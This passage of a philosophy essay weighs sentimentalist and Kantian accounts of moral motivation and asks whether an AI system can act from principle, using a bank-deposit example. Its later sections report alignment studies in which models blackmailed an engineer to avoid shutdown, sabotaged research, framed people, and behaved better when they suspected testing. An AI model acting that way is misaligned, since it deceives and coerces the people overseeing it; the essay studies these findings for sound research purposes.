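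Prinz can explain the disgust results differently. If a moral judgment is a standing disposition to feel, as he holds, a bad smell should not change it much, just as a headache does not change whom a person loves. This reply is consistent, but sentimentalists who dismiss failures to find an effect as irrelevant cannot also count positive results in their favour. Prinz co-authored a 2011 study with such a result, in which a bitter drink made people's moral judgments harsher.

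Shaun Nichols argues in *Sentimental Rules* (2004) that ordinary moral judgment combines rules with feelings that make some of them seem especially serious. He supported this with the case of a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. Many people thought this was wrong even if the host allowed it, and people who were easily disgusted were more likely to think so. But Landy and Goodwin cite a later study of spitting at a dinner party, in which the belief that the spitting had a bad effect on someone predicted people's verdicts better than their disgust did.

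Nichols can accept nearly everything May says about inference. On his view, people reason about whether an action breaks a rule, and their feelings explain why they came to care about rules against harm. The two disagree about where the reasoning starts. When someone judges that a man acted wrongly because he hurt a child on purpose, May can show that the judgment depends on beliefs about the harm and the intention. He has more difficulty showing that a person who had never felt anything at another's pain would treat the harm as a reason. Studies of psychopaths have not settled this question, because their results conflict and their subjects are not entirely without feeling.

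May's rationalism is also more modest than Kant's. Even if all human moral judgment were inference, the inferences might start from rules that people learned as children rather than from a law that binds every rational being.

### Why conduct does not reveal duty

Kant had already made his 1793 concession, that nobody can be certain of having acted purely from duty, in the second section of the *Groundwork* (4:407). He writes that even when duty is the only motive we can find for a great sacrifice, self-love may have been the real cause, since we like to flatter ourselves with a nobler motive than we had. He adds that when we look closely at people's plans, we keep meeting the "dear self".

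Batson later found good evidence of this kind of self-flattery. He asked students to assign one pleasant task and one dull task between themselves and another person, and gave them a coin to toss if they wished. Most agreed that tossing the coin was the fairest method, and about half did so. Of those who tossed it, around 90% gave themselves the pleasant task, when a fair toss would have given it to about half of them. Afterwards they thought they had acted more morally than those who had not tossed the coin. May takes such behaviour to show that moral beliefs motivate people to some extent, since people who did not care about fairness would not bother with the coin. Batson concludes that people want to appear fair, even to themselves, without having to give up the pleasant task.

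Experimenters can test whether people act from duty by removing other motives one at a time. Making the choice anonymous rules out the desire for a good reputation, and letting people walk away rules out the wish to escape an unpleasant sight. If people still do the right thing, it becomes more likely that they did it because it was right. But experimenters cannot remove the prospect of self-contentment, because anyone who believes he is doing his duty can expect to be content with himself. Making people believe that they were not doing their duty would remove that prospect, but it would also remove the motive being tested.

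For the same reason, no experiment can show that nobody acts from duty. If a brain scan showed strong activity in a trustee's reward areas as he handed over the money, the egoist would say the trustee was seeking that pleasure, and Kant could say the activity resulted from the trustee's having accepted the law. Experiments can still count against some of what Kant says about human beings. He claims that no human being entirely lacks moral feeling, and one well-documented exception would refute this. A psychologist could also test his prediction about the deposit by asking children.

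## Whether an artificial agent can act from principle

Kant meant the moral law to hold for every rational being, human or not, so a machine might in principle be subject to it. Suppose a bank puts an AI system in charge of its dormant accounts, and the system finds an unrecorded deposit whose owner has died. It pays the money to the heirs, although it could have credited it to the bank without anyone noticing. The payment has legality because it conforms to duty, but it has morality only if the system paid because the heirs had a right to the money.

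### Schönecker's argument from moral feeling

In *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection he edited with Hyeongjoo Kim, Schönecker argues that no computer can act from duty. He accepts that a computer might work out what duty requires, because the universal-law test seems formal enough for a program to run. He bases his argument on feeling and sets aside the more familiar Kantian argument that practical reason is free, whereas physical laws determine everything a computer does.

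1. For a being that can be tempted, the moral law is a command.
2. Such a being knows that the command binds it only through the feeling of respect.
3. A feeling requires someone who feels it.
4. Computers feel nothing.
5. A computer therefore cannot know that the law binds it, and cannot act from duty.

The second step relies on Schönecker's disputed reading of Kant. Anyone who thinks that people know the moral law's authority by reason and feel its effects afterwards can reject the argument at that step.

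The third step is stronger. Schönecker contrasts feeling with thinking. He is not convinced that thinking requires a self, because combining ideas may require only a control unit. One might argue otherwise from Kant's claim that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany all my ideas, and conclude that a computer cannot think because it has no self. But a pain cannot exist unless someone feels it.

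To support the fourth step, Schönecker uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so her physical knowledge had left something out. Schönecker says that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one. The second claim does not follow from the first. Mary could also know everything about a neighbour's brain without learning what he feels. If the thought experiment succeeds, we cannot tell from full knowledge of a mechanism whether it has experiences, so we cannot conclude from such knowledge that computers have none.

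Schönecker admits that if minds evolved from unconscious matter, one might also arise in a computer. He thinks this very unlikely, because even a single living cell is extremely complex and a computer is primitive by comparison. In his view, we have no more reason to credit a computer with a mind than to credit a sewing machine with one. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, describe the internal processes of current AI systems as rivalling ours in complexity. Schönecker can therefore no longer treat simplicity as evidence that these systems feel nothing, although their complexity does not prove that they feel anything.

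He adds that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason, and reason is not physical. The same argument would exclude human brains. Kant avoids that result by holding that a person whose actions have natural causes is also free, considered as he is in himself. But nobody can observe which physical things are free in this sense, so we cannot tell from a computer's circuits that it is not.

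### A holy will or no will

Kant thinks that God knows the moral law without feeling respect for it, since respect presupposes sensibility and an obstacle to overcome. So a lack of feeling does not by itself exclude practical reason. Schönecker sees this difficulty and asks whether a computer that always followed a moral algorithm would have a perfectly good will. He answers that it would have no will. An act of will is about something, as the trustee's decision to pay is about the heirs, and Schönecker holds that a computer's states are not about anything.

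If this answer is right, machines cannot act from principle because they lack a will, and their lack of feeling no longer explains much. Schönecker also acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether a computer's states can be about things. John Searle compared a computer to a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. The comparison is persuasive for a program that only exchanges symbols, but less so for a system that tracks accounts, looks for the heirs, and tries another route when a payment fails. This is because it is hard to explain what such a system does without saying what its states are about.

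In the same collection, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker ask which of Kant's two kinds of rational being a robot would resemble. They think it could not have a holy will, because its rules can conflict. A self-driving car may have a rule to protect human life and a lower-level rule to keep its passengers comfortable. Similarly, the bank's system may have instructions to increase profits. A robot would therefore have to resemble a human being and meet Kant's conditions for human beings. It would need a free will, autonomy, and some way for the law to affect it.

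Benossi and Bernecker follow Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek in taking autonomy to mean that a being's own reason makes the law binding on it, not that the being invents the law. They argue that a robot cannot be autonomous in this sense, and that it follows its rules blindly instead of acting on its idea of a rule. The moral law would come from what Kant calls "an alien hand" whether engineers programmed it into the robot or the robot learned it from experience.

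In the passage Benossi and Bernecker quote, however, Kant is worried about what directs a person's actions, not about where the person first learned the law. They themselves cite his statement that virtue "can and must be taught". They would need to show that engineers continue to direct a machine in a way that parents do not direct their grown children. This would be easy to show for many present systems, since a developer can change how the system behaves overnight. But that control is a fact about how people treat these systems, and it would not hold for every possible machine.

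Benossi and Bernecker demand less feeling than Schönecker does. They point out that psychopaths may be responsible despite having a defective emotional life, whereas babies have normal emotions and are not responsible. They still require the law to have some effect on a robot that can deviate from it, but they do not say that the effect must be conscious. Suppose that whenever the bank's system recognized a debt, some internal state made the bank's profit count for less in the system's choice. That state would do part of what Kant says respect does. It would involve no humiliation or elevation, but Kantians who treat the feeling of respect as a by-product should not object to that.

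### What a sentimentalist should say

A sentimentalist about judgment should say that the bank's system doesn't judge anything right or wrong unless it can feel. For Hume, our praise consists in the feeling itself, so a system without feelings could at most predict what people would praise. It would be like Hutcheson's rational observer with no moral sense.

A sentimentalist about motivation can more readily allow that a machine has desires. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain, some philosophers think that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, while others think it is to be disposed to bring it about. Michael Smith belongs to the second group, and by his definition a machine could want the heirs to have their money without feeling anything. Hume's calm passions, which we know mostly by their effects, resemble desires of this kind. A Humean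 could therefore say that the machine wants to pay the heirs without judging it right to do so. This sounds odd, but we might say something similar of an animal that protects its young.

Sentimentalists also have no reason to care that a machine's motives came from its makers. Hutcheson thought God gave people their moral sense. If engineers somehow built a machine that felt sympathy for the heirs, the fact that they had planned it would not make the sympathy less genuine.

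### Three meanings of "only trained"

Critics of AI often say that a system's good conduct is only trained. They may mean that the system's disposition to behave well came from outside, that it is a pattern and not a rule the system has grasped, or that the system behaves well for the sake of reward.

Getting its rules from others does not in itself prevent a machine from acting from principle, because everyone with a good upbringing got rules that way too. The trustee's parents may have taught him to give things back long before he could ask why, but that doesn't matter if he can now see for himself that he owes the money. A child can also grow up to question what his parents taught him. A machine that could never do this would be less like him, but the objection would then be that it cannot reflect on its rules, wherever they came from.

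The charge that a disposition is a mere pattern is more serious, and it applies to some well-brought-up people. A man may return borrowed umbrellas and lost wallets because he learned to as a boy, and never ask what these cases have in common. When his employer overpays him by mistake, he may not see that he should return that money too. Someone who grasps the rule can apply it to new cases, recognize exceptions, and explain why the rule does or doesn't apply.

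Schönecker cites Kant's argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that we can learn judgment, the ability to see whether a case falls under a rule, only through practice. If applying each rule required a further rule, that rule would require another, and so on without end. Schönecker declines to defend the further argument that computers lack judgment because they have only rules, since quick human judgments may themselves depend on unconscious weighing that follows rules.

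The charge about reward is ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a model does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward then explains why the model has its dispositions, but it need not be what the model is trying to get. Similarly, a boy may become honest because his parents praised honesty, and later be honest without thinking of praise. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* applies a similar distinction to bad behaviour. It attributes most of this behaviour to badly designed rewards for hard-to-check tasks, but suggests that it probably comes from something like unconscious habits rather than a goal the systems actively pursue.

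If the bank's system paid the heirs only to get a high score, it would be like Kant's shopkeeper, and its conduct would have legality without morality. Many people are like the shopkeeper, but we would hardly say that someone had been brought up well if he was honest only when it benefited him.

### Conformity that survives a change of circumstances

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar propose a test for whether a machine without feelings acts from principle. They begin with the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens must be able to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act from them "and not merely in accordance with" them. Rawls wanted to exclude people who obey fair rules only while it suits them and would break them as soon as the balance of power changed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that such people's obedience is defective because it is fragile, not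 because it lacks a certain feeling. They conclude that acting from a principle means conforming to it in a way that would survive changes of circumstance, including changes that made breaking it advantageous.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI systems meet Rawls's standard, but they see no reason why a machine could not. Machines would be easier to test than people. Experimenters could place the same system in the majority and then in the minority, change the wording of a problem, or follow its conduct over a long period. They could also alter its internal activity to find out which considerations affect its conclusions. Since people cannot be certain of their own motives, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it unfair to demand proof of a machine's motives.

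A Kantian can object that robust conformity is still only legality. Suppose a trustee has a phobia of holding other people's money. He would return every deposit, however much he stood to lose, but not because he owed it. Robustness is also not necessary for acting from duty. An unreliable man may return a deposit today simply because he owes it, and give in to temptation tomorrow. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe something closer to virtue, which Kant regards as a lasting strength, than to the morality of a single action.

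They also suggest that a monitor inside the system, which blocks any proposed action that breaks the rules, could function as a moral motive. But we would not call the trustee honest if a guard stopped his hand whenever he reached for the money. One could reply that the monitor is part of the system, as conscience is part of a person. This is plausible only if the monitor affects what the system proposes next, as conscience affects what a person wants to do next.

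The proposal is stronger if we specify which changes matter. The man with the phobia would also get rid of money he had been given as a present. A man who acts on the principle that he must return what he owes would keep the present, because he does not owe it. Good evidence of acting from principle would therefore be conduct that changes with what the principle requires and stays the same when only the incentives change. This test rules out phobias and ordinary self-interest, but not a constant desire to pay one's debts. Kant would ask whether that desire came before the person's recognition of the law or resulted from it.

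Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can leave Kant's question open, because Rawls requires citizens to be reliable but doesn't require their motives to be pure. Another response is to accept that machines have only legality. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) starts from Kant's distinction between legality and morality and separates legal from moral agency. The law could then treat an AI system as an agent, as it treats a company, without anyone having to decide whether the system has moral motives.

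### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

Developers have begun to test how far good conduct spreads beyond the cases they train on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. Its main tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

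| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with ethical reasons stated | 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasons stated | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To produce the examples with reasons, the researchers told a model to respond in line with its values, then removed this instruction before training on the responses. Many of the responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of simply ignoring the temptation.

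The advice examples were less like the tests, because a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Typically, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should act and why. Without this rewriting, misconduct fell only to 19%, so advice alone achieved little, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the reasoning.

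Training on cases like the tests also did not improve the model's behaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did better in one such audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. It had apparently learned something closer to a pattern than a principle.

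Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This counts against crediting the model with a principle, because someone who understands why sabotage is wrong doesn't think it less wrong when they go by another name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned earlier from texts about how AIs behave, including science fiction. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They warn that a model may memorize the constitution without internalizing it.

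A rationalist might welcome the result about advice, because practice in judging other people's dilemmas improved the model's conduct in its own. But the "reasons" in this study are explanations the model gives to a user, and the researchers did not show that the model acts on them. Training also differs from persuasion because it adjusts the model itself, while the Californian students could reject the argument they heard against eating meat. Training is more like an upbringing than an ethics class, and a Humean can say that it gave the model a new desire, which shows in both its advice and its conduct.

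### Rival constitutions and failures to generalize

If training can instil a principle, it matters whether the same method could instil the opposite one. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on four ethical constitutions. One was Kantian, one was consequentialist and one was based on Aristotle's account of virtue. The fourth described a subordinate whose goals other people set. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

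For each constitution, a larger model revised the answers to harmful requests. Del Pinal and colleagues then trained Mistral on 500 of these revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The training covered many kinds of harmful request for some versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. Even the narrowly trained versions became much safer in general, and the worst of them gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

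The researchers then asked each version whether it would make each of 360 statements, such as that it has a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. Consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and Kantian training did the opposite. Training on virtue made less difference because the original model already agreed with statements about virtue. The subordinate versions often hedged.

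When a model says it follows duty whatever the consequences, it may therefore be saying so because of the constitution its trainers chose. The same could be true of a student with a Kantian teacher, but the student can compare the teacher's arguments with those of a utilitarian. To explain their results, Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters from its first training texts, and that later training draws out one of them. If so, the Kantian version may be simulating a Kantian character. Their safety test cannot rule this out, because all reasonable ethical theories recommend refusing most of the same requests. A harder test would put the models in situations where the constitutions require different actions.

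They also found that the best constitution depends on how much the test differs from the training. The version based on virtue was the safest after broad training, while the consequentialist version was the safest after training on harassment alone.

Other attempts to spread good conduct have failed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes one, using a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On more realistic tasks where a model acts for itself, they did not differ significantly overall, and on some tests the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved best. This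 does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who used different documents and found that their improvements survived later training, but it shows that reading about good conduct is not always enough to make a model behave better.

Good scores can also mislead. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like the tests makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced four case studies of misconduct by leading models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that such tests are only proxies for misconduct in real use. Models also often suspect they are being tested, which, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is why Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misconduct in Anthropic's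 evaluations.

When a model also behaves well in new situations, it has probably learned more than how to respond to particular cases. But what it learned could be a principle, a general desire for certain outcomes, or a habit of acting as an admirable character would. All three would lead to the same conduct in most situations. They might lead to different conduct in Kant's harder version of the deposit case, where the heirs are rich and wasteful and the trustee's own children are hungry. The principle requires him to pay the heirs, but in many stories an admirable character would feed the children.

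### Reasoning from an explicit rule

A program can also reason from a moral rule that its designer has written out. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) turns the universal-law test into a system of formal logic, using Korsgaard's practical reading of the test. In one example, Karli wants money to travel and considers falsely promising Jan that she will repay it.

1. The system starts from Karli's maxim: to get money for travel, she will make Jan a false promise.
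2. It replaces the names with variables to make a universal law. Everyone who wants money for travel makes somebody a false promise.
3. It adds some facts. Someone else also wants money for travel, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them.
4. It follows that in the world of the universal law nobody believes these promises, so they bring in no money.
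5. But in acting on her maxim, Karli treats her promise as a way to get money. She would have to will both that it works and that it does not, so the maxim is impermissible.

Because the system evaluates purposes as well as actions, it can condemn Karli for cutting someone with a knife to get a job but allow a surgeon to cut a willing patient. It can also derive a duty to help others. Everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, and nobody can will anything unless they are alive, so Karli cannot will a world in which nobody helps.

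The third step of the argument about promises assumes too much, because people go on believing promises even though some people break them. Olson admits that his logic cannot yet express this. He also has to supply the maxims himself, and the verdict depends on how he describes them. If he described a murder as destroying a collection of cells, the system might permit it. A dishonest trustee could describe his plan as leaving some money in a drawer. Recognizing that this money is a deposit takes the kind of judgment that Kant thought people acquire only through practice, and language models may be better at it than Olson's logic.

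Anyone can check how each verdict of Olson's system follows from the rule, so the system can't be said merely to repeat a pattern. But nothing in it inclines it to act on its verdicts. In the terms of Kant's early lectures, it has a standard for judging actions but no incentive to do them. A trained language model is nearly the opposite, since it is disposed to act in certain ways, but nobody can yet identify the principle, if there is one, on which it acts.

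A developer could connect the logic to the bank's system, so that the system made whatever payments the logic required. A Humean would say that the developer had supplied the missing desire. Korsgaard could reply that people also need a disposition to act on their conclusions, and that this disposition cannot be another desire. If she is right, a built-in connection between verdict and action is not a defect. But suppose the developer reversed the connection, so that the system made only the payments that the logic prohibited. If nothing in the system resisted the change, the verdicts had controlled its payments but had never been its own reasons for making them.
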